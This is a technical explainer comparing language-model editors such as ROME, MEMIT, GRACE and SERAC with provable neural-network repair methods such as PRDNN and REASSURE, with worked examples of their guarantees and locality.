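# Language model editors compared with provable neural network repair: ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and SERAC

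## What model editing and provable repair each try to do

Model editing and provable repair are two ways of correcting a trained neural network without retraining it. A model edit is meant to change the network's output on chosen inputs and leave its other outputs unchanged. Provable repair has much the same aim, but it also produces a proof that the changed network meets a stated requirement. Research on editing developed around facts in language models, and research on repair around image classifiers and aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Many terms appear in both fields, often with different meanings.

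*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. An engineer could correct this error with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which the same paper introduced. The engineer would take the vector that represents "Robert Millikan" inside one middle layer, compute a second vector that leads the model to complete a sentence about his field with "physics", and change one weight matrix so that the first vector produces the second. The engineer would then test the edited model with other wordings of the question and with questions about other scientists.

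A provable repair would start from the requirement that "physics" outscore each alternative by some margin on this prompt. At the point where the answer should come, the model has computed a vector h, and it scores every word in its vocabulary by multiplying h by an output matrix. The engineer writes the requirement as inequalities between these scores and passes them to a solver, which either returns a new output matrix that satisfies them all or reports that it found none. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses inequalities of this kind to suppress toxic words in generated text. Because h stays fixed and no nonlinear step follows the output matrix, the gap between two scores is exactly linear in the matrix's weights, so the solver's answer involves no approximation. The proof covers a rewording of the prompt, or a question about Marie Curie, only if the engineer adds inequalities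 for it.

### The parts of a transformer that matter for editing

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one, its hidden state. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Layer l changes the hidden state of a token like this:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

The term a(l) comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m(l) comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, often called the feed-forward layer, which works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the output matrix turns the final token's hidden state into logits, one score per vocabulary token, and the model converts these into probabilities for the next token.

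The MLP block is where ROME and its successor MEMIT make their changes. It has two steps:

k = σ(W_in γ(h(l−1) + a(l)))

m(l) = W k

Here γ rescales the vector and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. The intermediate vector k typically has four times as many entries as the hidden state, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

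One can read this block as a memory. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats each neuron as a separate memory cell. The neuron's incoming weights respond to some pattern in the text, and the stronger the match, the more of its outgoing weights the block adds to the output. ROME and MEMIT use a coarser view from Meng and colleagues, who treat the whole vector k as a key and the whole vector W k as the value the layer returns for it. (The "keys" and "values" in attention are unrelated.) A fact about Millikan is then a pair, with a key that represents the name and a value that encodes what the model associates with it.

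On this reading, changing a fact means changing the value that W returns for its key. Changing W can also affect other outputs, because the same matrix multiplies the keys for every token of every prompt. If W becomes W + Δ, the layer's output for a key k changes by Δk, so it is unchanged only if Δk is zero.

### Two families of editor

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, sort editors by whether they modify the model's own weights. ROME and MEMIT do, and belong to the locate-then-edit family. Their designers first identified which layers and which token matter for recalling a fact, by corrupting the name in the prompt and seeing which internal states, once restored, brought the right answer back. For facts about a named subject the answer was the MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. The editor then solves for a weight change that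 gives the chosen keys new values while disturbing a sample of other keys as little as possible. That sample is the preservation set, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, note that it usually comes from a background corpus such as Wikipedia. ROME writes one fact at a time, MEMIT hundreds or thousands together. (Other weight-changing editors, such as MEND, train a second network to predict the update.)

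Memory-based editors leave the model's weights unchanged and add a store of edits and a gate, which tests whether any stored edit applies to the current input. SERAC (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, 2022) is the simplest example. It saves each edit as text, and a small classifier estimates whether a new input falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a second model, smaller than the original, answers using the edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. GRACE stores its edits inside the network, as a codebook of keys and replacement values at one layer, and applies an edit when the current hidden state is close enough to a stored key. Yao and colleagues classify GRACE under "additional parameters" instead of memory, while *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) groups it with SERAC as parameter-preserving. The second grouping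 is more useful for questions about guarantees because both editors have a gate.

When a memory-based editor's gate is closed, the original computation runs and the output cannot change, whereas a weight edit has no comparable off state. It is hard to know which inputs close the gate, and a classifier's good test score does not establish this for every input.

### What a specification is

A provable repair needs a precise target. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a set of inputs X with linear constraints on the output:

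for all x in X, A f(x) ≤ b

Here f(x) is the network's output vector, and each row of the matrix A, with the matching entry of b, gives one inequality. A and b may differ from one part of X to another. To require that the network choose class i, we write one row for each other class j, giving the inequality f_j(x) − f_i(x) ≤ 0. The condition on "physics" in the Millikan example has the same form, with tokens in place of classes and a margin on the right-hand side.

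In a pointwise specification, X is a finite list of inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur's motivating example is a photograph of a fox squirrel that an image classifier labelled a sea lion with 99% confidence. In a region specification, X contains infinitely many points, such as every image on the straight line between a clean handwritten digit and a fogged copy of it, which covers every amount of fog in between. They also give a toy network with one input and one output, where f(0.5) = −0.5 and f(1.5) = −1. A pointwise specification for it requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5 and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5, but does not constrain the inputs in between. A region specification requires an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5.

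Text complicates this because prompts are discrete, with no straight line from one question to another. A region guarantee for a language model therefore has to concern vectors inside the model, either token embeddings or later hidden states. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves statements about small networks over such regions. Its certificate proves that no counterexample exists anywhere in the region. The certificate covers a paraphrase only if the paraphrase's vectors fall inside the region, which must be checked separately.

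### What a repair method can promise

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, set out the properties a good repair should have. They work with ReLU networks, in which each neuron passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. Such a network divides its input space into linear regions. Within each region, the same neurons are active and the network computes a single linear function.

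A repair method is sound if every network it returns meets the specification on the inputs it was meant to fix. It is complete if it finds a repair whenever one exists, so completeness depends on which changes count as repairs. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm either repairs a chosen layer or shows that no change to that layer would work within their modified architecture. Fu and Li still mark it as incomplete in their comparison, presumably because the bug might be fixable some other way. Their own method, REASSURE, adds a small patch network to the original and can always find a patch for a buggy input.

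A minimal repair is the smallest possible, but the two papers measure size differently. Sotoudeh and Thakur minimise the change in the weights. Fu and Li minimise the largest change in the output over the whole input domain, arguing that a single altered weight can affect the output everywhere. Their objection seems right, because a small weight change, though a sensible precaution, doesn't usefully limit the change in behaviour unless one can also show how much the network amplifies it.

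Locality means that outputs outside the intended region do not change. Fu and Li define this exactly, requiring the new network to compute the same function as the old one on any linear region that does not touch the repaired region. Sotoudeh and Thakur also seek locality, but through minimal weight changes, which Fu and Li do not accept as a guarantee.

A continuous function cannot jump at a border, so a patch has to fade out over a thin strip outside the repaired region, which changes some outputs there. Fu and Li's condition of limited side effect allows such changes but requires that any neighbouring region which met the specification before the repair still meet it afterwards. More broadly, a side effect is any change in behaviour outside an edit's intended scope, harmful or not.

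### The same aims, measured on test prompts

Researchers judge model edits by three main criteria. An edit has efficacy (or reliability) if the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, generalisation if it also does so for paraphrases of that prompt, and locality (or specificity) if its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. The intended scope of an edit can include more than paraphrases. If the edit is that Boris Johnson is the UK prime minister, Mitchell and colleagues also include in its scope the true-or-false question of whether Theresa May holds the office.

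Yao and colleagues define a successful edit as one that returns the new answer on every input in scope and the old model's answer on every input out of scope. As an ideal, this is as strict as anything in the repair literature. When they measure edits, however, they average over inputs instead of requiring success on every one.

| Aim | As a provable guarantee | As editing papers measure it |
|---|---|---|
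| The fix works | A f(x) ≤ b for every x in X | Efficacy: share of edited prompts with the new answer |
| It extends to related inputs | The same inequality over a whole region | Generalisation: mean accuracy on sampled paraphrases |
| Nothing else changes | New and old outputs equal for every x outside the region | Locality: share of sampled unrelated prompts with the same answer |

The convention has lasted into 2026. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), the MEND paper, defined edit success as average accuracy and locality as a small expected divergence between old and new outputs. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) still reports locality as the proportion of outputs that stay unchanged.

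Meng and colleagues tested ROME by editing GPT-2 XL with 7,500 records from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts to insert. Efficacy was 100.0%, meaning that the edited model rated the new object above the true one in practically every case, though not necessarily above every other word. On paraphrased prompts, the figure was 96.4%. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the original object was still correct, the unedited model preferred that object 78.1% of the time and the edited model 75.4%. The difference of 2.7 points is a net figure, so it does not show how many preferences became wrong and how many became right by accident.

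Averages also don't show how damage is distributed. Yao and colleagues measured 99.19% locality for ROME on the larger model GPT-J with question-answering data, so about 8 in 1,000 test predictions changed. Papers usually apply each edit to a fresh copy of the model and average over all the edits, so a locality of 99% could mean that every edit changes the predictions on 1% of prompts, or that 1% of edits change the predictions on all of them. Somebody deploying a single edit would need to know which.

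An edit is unverified if it comes without a proof, and *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ROME, MEMIT and similar editors as heuristic in this sense. The scores above show that most of their edits still do what the designers intended on most of the prompts tried. A repair that comes with a proof can still have faults. Fu and Li, for example, describe Sotoudeh and Thakur's method as sound but say it doesn't limit side effects.

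Model editing and provable repair differ less when the fix only has to hold on a finite list of prompts. Running the edited model on each prompt shows whether the fix worked there, about as reliably as a proof would. WARP itself uses a linear approximation to search for a repair, and the result is confirmed by checking the final network. An editor followed by such a check can therefore certify its fix on the listed prompts. If the check fails, however, the editor cannot show that no repair was possible, as a complete method can. The check also gives no assurance about unlisted paraphrases or about unrelated prompts whose answers the edit should not have changed.

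## How provable repair methods obtain their guarantees

A linear program sufficed for the Millikan repair because nothing nonlinear follows a language model's output matrix. The output does not respond linearly to changes in the weights of earlier layers, so the same program does not apply there. There are two established solutions. Sotoudeh and Thakur altered the network's architecture so that its output responds linearly to the weights of any one layer. Fu and Li kept every original weight unchanged and added a small network alongside. Both pairs prove that the repaired network meets its specification, but only Fu and Li also prove something about inputs the specification does not cover.

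### Repairing the weights of one layer

Sotoudeh and Thakur's toy network shows where the difficulty comes from. For inputs x above zero it computes

f(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

which slopes down to −1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. Suppose an engineer doubles the weight on x in the second term, making it ReLU(2x − 1). The function now rises on the right instead of staying flat, and the second neuron switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. So a single weight sets both the slope of a linear piece and the place where that piece begins. At a fixed input such as x = 0.75, raising the weight from 1 has no effect until it passes 4/3, and then the output starts to climb. A linear program can't represent a kink like this, and exact repair of even one layer is NP-hard.

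Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, which other researchers call PRDNN after its code, separates the two roles by running two copies of the network. The activation copy runs as usual and records which neurons are on. The value copy computes the output, but it takes its on/off settings from the activation copy, whatever its own neurons receive. The copies start out identical, so together they compute exactly what the original network did. The repair then changes one layer of the value copy only. For any given input the on/off settings stay fixed, every later step is linear, and the new output is

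f'(x) = f(x) + J Δ

where Δ lists the changes to the layer's weights and J holds the derivatives of the output with respect to them. For an ordinary network this formula would be an approximation, good for small changes. Here it is exact for changes of any size. Smooth activation functions such as tanh fit the scheme too, because the value copy can use the tangent line at the point that the activation copy has computed.

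The toy specification asked for an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. Call the change in the first term's weight a, the change in the second term's weight b, and the change in its constant c. Then

f'(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a

f'(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The specification turns these into four inequalities. The smallest change that satisfies them, measured by the sum of its absolute values, is a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0. It gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2, which only just satisfy the bounds.

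Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that if the program has a solution, the repaired network meets the specification at every listed point, and no smaller change to the edited layer would achieve this. If the program has no solution, the engineer can try another layer.

The same program can handle a region specification. The activation copy never changes, so the borders between the network's linear pieces stay fixed. A linear function maps a polygon into a convex set exactly when it maps the polygon's corners into that set, so the program can impose the specification only at the corners of the pieces, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points. For the toy region specification (an output between −0.8 and −0.4 from x = 0.5 to x = 1.5), the key points are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with 1 counted twice because two pieces meet there. Changing only a, to −0.2, satisfies the specification at all of them.

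This step requires piecewise-linear activation functions and a full list of the network's linear pieces inside the region. In practice, Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute that list only for lines and planes in the input space.

### Why a minimal weight change is not a local one

These proofs cover only the inputs in the specification. In the pointwise repair above, the engineer listed two inputs, but the output changes at every positive input, by −0.6x below x = 1 and by about +0.53x above it. Negative inputs keep their original outputs only because they use a different neuron, which the repair did not change. The repaired function also jumps at x = 1, from −1.6 to about −0.47, although the original was continuous there. Fu and Li object to the two-copy design partly because of this discontinuity.

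In a real network, the weight change acts on every input that activates the affected neurons, which in a wide layer may be nearly all inputs. Edits to a transformer's weight matrices have the same problem.

This matters more for some tasks than for others. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, on 752 photographs, only 18.6% of which it had labelled correctly. They tried ten layers. Seven could be repaired so that the network labelled all 752 photographs correctly, two provably could not, and one run timed out. With the best layer, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning, which means further training on the same photographs, lowered it by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings.

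They also repaired a digit classifier along 100 lines from clean digits to fogged copies, a total of 16,024 key points. Changing the last layer raised accuracy on other fogged digits from 19.5% to 65.5% and lowered accuracy on clean digits by 5.9 points.

The best result came from ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired one of these networks on ten two-dimensional slices of its five-dimensional input space. The repair also fixed 5,176 of 5,466 known failures outside those slices, and it broke none of the 5,466 test points that the network had previously got right. Fine-tuning broke 650 of those points. Here it was useful that a weight change affects many inputs, because the repair extended to failures it had not been given. But the absence of newly broken points was measured on a sample, as locality scores are in the editing literature.

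### Adding a patch network

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, returns the network f + h, where f is the original network and h is the patch. It starts from one faulty input and finds the linear region A that contains that input. Each neuron's on/off state at that input gives one linear inequality, and A is the set of inputs that satisfy them all.

Inside A the patch adds a correction p(x) = cx + d, where a linear program chooses c and d to minimize the largest value of |p| on A, subject to f + p meeting the specification throughout A. Fu and Li use linear-programming duality to get an equivalent program that doesn't require listing the corners of A, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of inequalities. REASSURE can therefore patch whole regions in the 784-dimensional space of digit images, while PRDNN is limited to regions of at most two dimensions.

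A second component, the support network, confines the correction to A. For each inequality, let s be the amount by which an input satisfies it, so that s is negative when the inequality fails. The support network computes

g(s) = ReLU(γs + 1) − ReLU(γs)

which is 1 when the inequality holds and slides to 0 as the violation grows to 1/γ. The engineer chooses γ, and a larger value gives a thinner margin. With n inequalities, the overall support is

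g_A(x) = ReLU(g(s₁) + … + g(sₙ) − n + 1)

This equals 1 on A and 0 wherever at least one inequality fails by 1/γ or more. The patch combines the two parts:

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K g_A(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K g_A(x) − K)

Here K is an upper bound on |p| over all inputs. On A, the K terms cancel, so h equals p. Beyond the margin, neither ReLU receives a positive input, so h is exactly zero.

Fu and Li illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

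f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

The specification requires an output between 0 and 2, but f(0.9, 0.9) = 2.6. Both neurons are on at that point, so A is the part of the square where x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1 and 2x₁ ≥ x₂, and on it f equals 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. The paper's correction is −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. With γ = 10 and K = 1, the patch acts as follows on three inputs:

| Input | Position | Support | Patch adds | Output before | Output after |
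|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | Inside A | 1 | −0.9 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| (0.35, 0.75) | In the margin | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | Outer edge of the margin | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

At (0.3, 0.7) the inequality 2x₁ ≥ x₂ fails by 0.1, which is exactly 1/γ, so the patch has just switched off.

The printed correction contains an error. At the corner (0.2, 0.4) of A, it lowers the output from 0, which the specification allows, to −0.3, which is below the lower bound. A program that enforced both bounds could not have returned this correction. Multiplying f by 2/3 throughout A would satisfy the specification. The output would then range from 0 to 2, and the largest change would be 1, the same as for the printed correction. The theorems are about the correction the program returns, so the error in the printed one doesn't affect them.

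### What Fu and Li prove

REASSURE is sound because h equals p on A, and p is a correction chosen to meet the specification there. It is complete because f is linear on A, so a correction can always cancel f and replace it with any permitted constant. PRDNN can't do this because a single weight change has to work for every listed point.

By the theorem on limited side effects, there is a number Γ such that, for every γ of at least Γ, the patch is local and correct neighbouring regions stay correct. To show that the neighbours stay correct, Fu and Li argue that the patch cuts each one into smaller linear pieces and that the output is permitted on the borders of those pieces. Since the permitted set is convex, the output is also permitted inside them.

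Repair can therefore be incremental, because a patch for a new region cannot make an earlier patched region incorrect. If two regions touch, however, both patches would be fully active on the shared border and would correct it twice. Fu and Li avoid this by applying the first correction, p₁, to both regions together and then adding the difference p₂ − p₁ on the second region alone.

A practical weakness is that the theorem establishes that Γ exists without giving its value, and Fu and Li leave a lower bound for γ to future work. For any positive γ, such as γ = 10, a single patched region is correct and nothing changes beyond the margin. However, an engineer would have to check whether the margin is thin enough to keep the neighbouring regions correct.

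The guarantees also differ in how much they depend on the network being piecewise linear. The linear program requires f to be linear on A. ReLU networks can meet this condition, as can convolutional networks with max-pooling, which can be rewritten using ReLUs. The support network does not depend on f, so h would be zero beyond the margin for any f, including a transformer, whose attention and smooth activation functions are not piecewise linear. For a transformer, the guarantee that nothing changes beyond the margin would still hold, but proving that the output is right throughout A would require another method.

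### How the patches performed

Fu and Li repaired a digit classifier on 100 test images it had misclassified, which raised its test accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the 100 repaired ones account for the whole gain, and the patches apparently had almost no effect on the rest. Repairing the same 100 images with PRDNN lowered accuracy to 96.1%.

The next test used a network for HCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu. The network gave wrong advice in 87 linear regions covered by a rule about intruders approaching from the left. REASSURE repaired all 87 in about 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. With PRDNN, accuracy fell to 85.6%. Fu and Li checked for side effects in 79 regions covered by the mirror-image rule, where the original network had been correct. REASSURE broke none of them, regardless of how many regions it had repaired. PRDNN broke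 up to 8% when it changed the first layer and up to 66% when it changed the last. Each REASSURE patch added an average of 66 parameters to a network of about 3,000.

For larger networks, A has too many inequalities for the linear program to be practical. Fu and Li instead attach the patch at a hidden layer and treat that layer's output, called the feature vector, as the input. They tested this on a version of the image classifier AlexNet with about 60 million parameters, attaching the patch at the third-from-last hidden layer. The patch corrected the network's output on all 50 faulty images and reduced validation accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%, compared with 68.9% after repair with PRDNN.

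Soundness and completeness still hold when the patch is applied to feature vectors instead of images, but locality then holds only among feature vectors. Two images that look nothing alike will receive the same correction if the earlier layers map them to the same region, and the inequalities that define the region don't show which images those are. Patches on a language model's hidden states, including GRACE's, have the same limitation.

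### Larger regions: PatchPro and ProRepair

REASSURE's regions come from the network's own structure, and for images they are very small. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of REASSURE on digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, in which 100 corrupted digits of each kind were repaired. Accuracy on clean digits stayed at 96.29%, and accuracy on corrupted digits outside the repair set rose from 75.26% to 75.39%. The paper concludes that REASSURE works essentially as a look-up table. That seems fair, though a look-up table is close to what one wants when the aim is to change only one answer.

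In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) let the engineer choose the region. Their method, PatchPro, surrounds each image with a box containing every version of it in which no pixel differs by more than r. PatchPro uses an ordinary membership test to check whether an input is in a box and, if it is, adds the output of that box's patch. The box has no margin, so the output can jump at its edge.

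A box may contain very many linear regions, which rules out a single linear program, so PatchPro trains the patch instead. The training loss comes from a verifier, DeepPoly, which computes an upper limit on how far any point in the box could violate the specification. Once the loss reaches zero, the limit proves that every point in the box meets the specification. If training stalls, PatchPro splits the box in two and continues training on the halves. On three networks that classify digits, it repaired up to 1,000 boxes at a time with no loss of accuracy. REASSURE fixed the listed images in every run it finished, but an automated attack always found another misclassified image in the same box.

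The box test alone would make PatchPro exactly local. However, Chi and colleagues also wanted to protect images outside every box, so they give each of these the patches of all repaired images to which the original network assigns the same label. With hundreds of repaired images and ten labels, almost any input can receive a patch. The method therefore gives up locality, and the unchanged accuracy is again shown only by tests, not proved. On larger image classifiers, PatchPro patches features and estimates their range from sampled attacks. A sample can miss part of the true range, so Chi and colleagues claim no proof for those repairs.

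Chi and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with Fu and Li's theorem. On 35 ACAS Xu networks, REASSURE changed an average of 85.1% of the decisions on test inputs, close to PRDNN's 88.8%, while PatchPro changed none. They don't explain REASSURE's figure. γ may have been too small, which would make REASSURE's margins wide and mean the theorem doesn't apply, but the published results aren't enough to tell. The result is at least a reason to measure side effects even for a method that has a locality theorem.

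Ma and colleagues went back to changing weights, partly because of the time and memory APRNN needed. APRNN, a 2023 successor to PRDNN, keeps the network's ordinary architecture but has to list every corner of a region. A box in 16 dimensions has 65,536 corners, and they report that APRNN needed over 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory to repair one such box.

ProRepair changes the early layers and leaves the later ones fixed. It first finds a small box of feature vectors for which the later layers provably give the right answer. It then trains the early layers until the faulty input's feature vector falls inside that box. To repair a whole region, it finds an input that appears to violate the specification badly, repairs it, and runs a verifier on the entire region. If the verifier cannot confirm the repair, ProRepair splits the region and repeats the process on the parts.

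ProRepair repaired all 36 ACAS Xu networks that violated a safety rule, while APRNN repaired 8. It also succeeded on 49 of 50 regions in which all 784 pixels of a digit could vary by only 0.001 each. It raised accuracy on corrupted digits outside the repair set to 88.08% but lowered accuracy on clean digits by 0.7 points. ProRepair is sound because it returns a network only after verifying every part of the specification. It isn't complete, because it can run out of attempts, and it doesn't guarantee locality, because every input passes through the layers it retrains.

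### What makes a patch local

Judged by their proofs alone, REASSURE is a local patch when γ is large enough, and PatchPro would be one without its extra allocation of patches. PRDNN, APRNN and ProRepair are not local patches by this standard, even if their measured side effects are small. The features below are the ones REASSURE combines, plus one that is needed when a patch acts on hidden states. They can be used to assess ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and SERAC.

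| Feature | How REASSURE provides it | Question for a model editor |
|---|---|---|
| A stated region | Linear inequalities that anyone can evaluate for any input | Can one compute whether the edit applies to a given prompt? |
| No change outside | The patch is exactly zero beyond a margin set by γ | Is the output identical to the old one, or only similar on tested prompts? |
| Correct throughout the region | The linear program covers every point of A | Does the fix hold across the region, or only at the edited prompt? |
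| Harmless margin | Neighbouring regions that met the specification still do, if γ is large enough | What happens to inputs just outside the intended scope? |
| Patches that coexist | A new patch cannot make an earlier patched region incorrect | Can a later edit undo or distort an earlier one? |
| A known link to inputs | Automatic for patches on raw inputs, lost for patches on features | Which prompts produce hidden states inside the region? |

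## How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a layer, and which equations they satisfy

ROME uses a short formula to compute a new weight matrix that returns exactly the chosen value for the chosen key. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and computes a best fit instead of an exact match. The same formulas show how the output changes for every other key, which determines whether the edits are local patches.

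### Choosing a layer

Meng and colleagues chose the layer using their causal tracing test, in which they corrupted the name in a prompt and then restored one internal state at a time. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" and measured how much restoring each state raised the probability of "Seattle".

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the average probability of the right answer was 27.0% without the noise and 8.5% with it. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points. Meng and colleagues then tested the MLP blocks and attention separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together. At the last token of the subject's name, the MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention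 only 1.6.

The evidence therefore points to a band of layers rather than a single layer. Meng and colleagues picked layer 18, near the middle of the band, and trial edits at each layer also generalised best there. Some individual cases differ from the averages. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", although ROME writes at the last token of the name.

The locations that tracing identifies are not necessarily the best ones to edit, according to earlier work by Hase and colleagues cited in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024). In the Mamba paper's own tests on Mamba, a language model without MLP blocks, ROME worked in a range of early and middle layers and on any of three matrices. The choice of layer affects how well an edit generalises, but ROME satisfies its equation in any layer.

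### Computing the key and the value

The key for "Robert Millikan" depends on the words that come before the name. Meng and colleagues therefore place N short random texts x_j in front of the subject s and average the resulting keys:

k* = (1/N) Σ k(x_j + s)

The ROME implementation uses 20 prefixes, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Without them, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

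ROME finds the value by gradient descent, searching for a vector z that makes the model give the new answer when z replaces the MLP block's output at the last token of the name. The loss has two terms. The first is the average of −log P(new answer) over the prefixed prompts, and the second penalises changes in how the model completes "Robert Millikan is a", so that the model still describes Millikan as a person and a scientist. No weights change during the search.

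The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss falls to 0.05, at which point the new answer has an average probability of at least 95%. If the steps run out first, v* is the last vector the search reached.

### The rank-one update

ROME now needs a matrix W' that returns v* for k* and disturbs other keys as little as possible. Let K hold a sample of existing keys, one per column, and V the values that the layer should keep returning for them. The problem is then

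minimise ‖W'K − V‖ subject to W'k* = v*

With C = KKᵀ, and on the assumption that W already fits the sample as well as any matrix can, the solution is

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Λ is a column vector, so every row of the update is a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k*, and the update has rank one. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys, taken from all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia articles, not only subjects' names. The whole edit took about two seconds on one GPU.

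Substituting k* into the formula gives W'k* = Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*. The equality is exact apart from rounding, and it proves what one layer outputs for one input vector.

The new matrix maps k* to v*, but this does not prove how the model will answer any prompt. Since k* is the average key over N prefixed texts, the key in an actual prompt will differ from it. By linearity, the values for those texts change by v* − Wk* on average, but not necessarily for each text. The new matrix also multiplies the keys of all the other tokens in the prompt, whereas the search for v* replaced the vector at only one token. ROME's efficacy is nearly 100%, so in practice these gaps rarely matter for the edited prompt itself.

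### The change at every other key

The update formula also gives the change at an arbitrary key k. This derivation is not taken from the ROME paper, but it needs only one line:

(W' − W)k = Λ(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) = s(k)(v* − Wk*), where s(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The edit shifts every key's value along the same line, by s(k) times the change at k*. The factor s(k) can be negative or greater than 1. If the edit changes anything, the shift is zero only on the hyperplane k*ᵀC⁻¹k = 0, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space of keys.

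A small example, also not from the paper, makes this concrete. Take keys and values with two entries each, and let

W = I, C = diag(4, 1), k* = (1, 1), v* = (1, 3)

The old value at k* is (1, 1), so the edit must add (0, 2). Since C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 1.25, Λ is (0, 1.6). The new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6).

| Key | Old value | Fraction s(k) | Shift | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
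| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 2) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.2 | (0, 0.4) | (1, 0.4) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (0, 1.6) | (0, 2.6) |
| (4, −1) | (4, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (4, −1) |
| (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 2 | (0, 4) | (10, 4) |

The key (1, 0) moves less than (0, 1) because the sampled keys used to compute C are larger in the first direction, so a change there would disturb them more. If ROME used the identity matrix instead of C, both keys would shift by (0, 1), and the total squared disturbance over the sample would be 5 instead of 3.2. The minimum for this edit is 3.2, so ROME can affect where the disturbance falls but can't avoid it. The last row shows that a long enough key can move further than the edited one.

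In a real layer the shifts are usually much smaller than in two dimensions. Over the sampled keys, the average of s(k)² is 1/q, where q = k*ᵀM⁻¹k* and M is the average of kkᵀ. When k* ranges over the sampled keys, the average of q is the number of entries in a key, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL. So if k* resembles a typical sampled key, the root-mean-square shift is about 1/√6400, or 1.25% of the intended change. This estimate isn't from the paper either, and keys for subjects' names may not be typical. But it suggests why a single ROME edit can leave most answers unchanged even though it isn't local.

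A linear edit is more likely to affect related subjects, because their internal vectors lie close to the edited subject's. Meng and colleagues chose CounterFact's neighbouring subjects for this reason.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues had already made the general point in *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024), writing that each ROME or MEMIT edit "pollutes the latent representation of every input". Strictly, an edit doesn't change the values for keys on the hyperplane, but an ordinary prompt would be unaffected only if the keys of all its tokens lay there. Sutton and colleagues conclude that it seems impossible to guarantee that such edits won't degrade the model, which is a slightly stronger claim than the algebra supports. A shift in a hidden value doesn't necessarily change the answer, and a bound on its effect on the later layers might prove that it doesn't.

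ROME is not a local patch by REASSURE's standard, because its edit is not confined to a particular region or to a margin around it.

### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, begin with a similar memory but drop the equality constraint. For a single layer, they stack the new keys into a matrix K₁ and the new values into V₁, and minimise the sum of two errors:

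‖W'K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖W'K₁ − V₁‖²

K₀ and V₀ stand for the keys and values to preserve. The solution is

W' = W + RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

R is the change that the new facts require. C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of old keys, so a larger λ gives those keys more weight. The paper gives 15,000 as a typical value of λ.

For a single fact, this update is ROME's multiplied by a fraction:

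c / (1 + c), where c = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*

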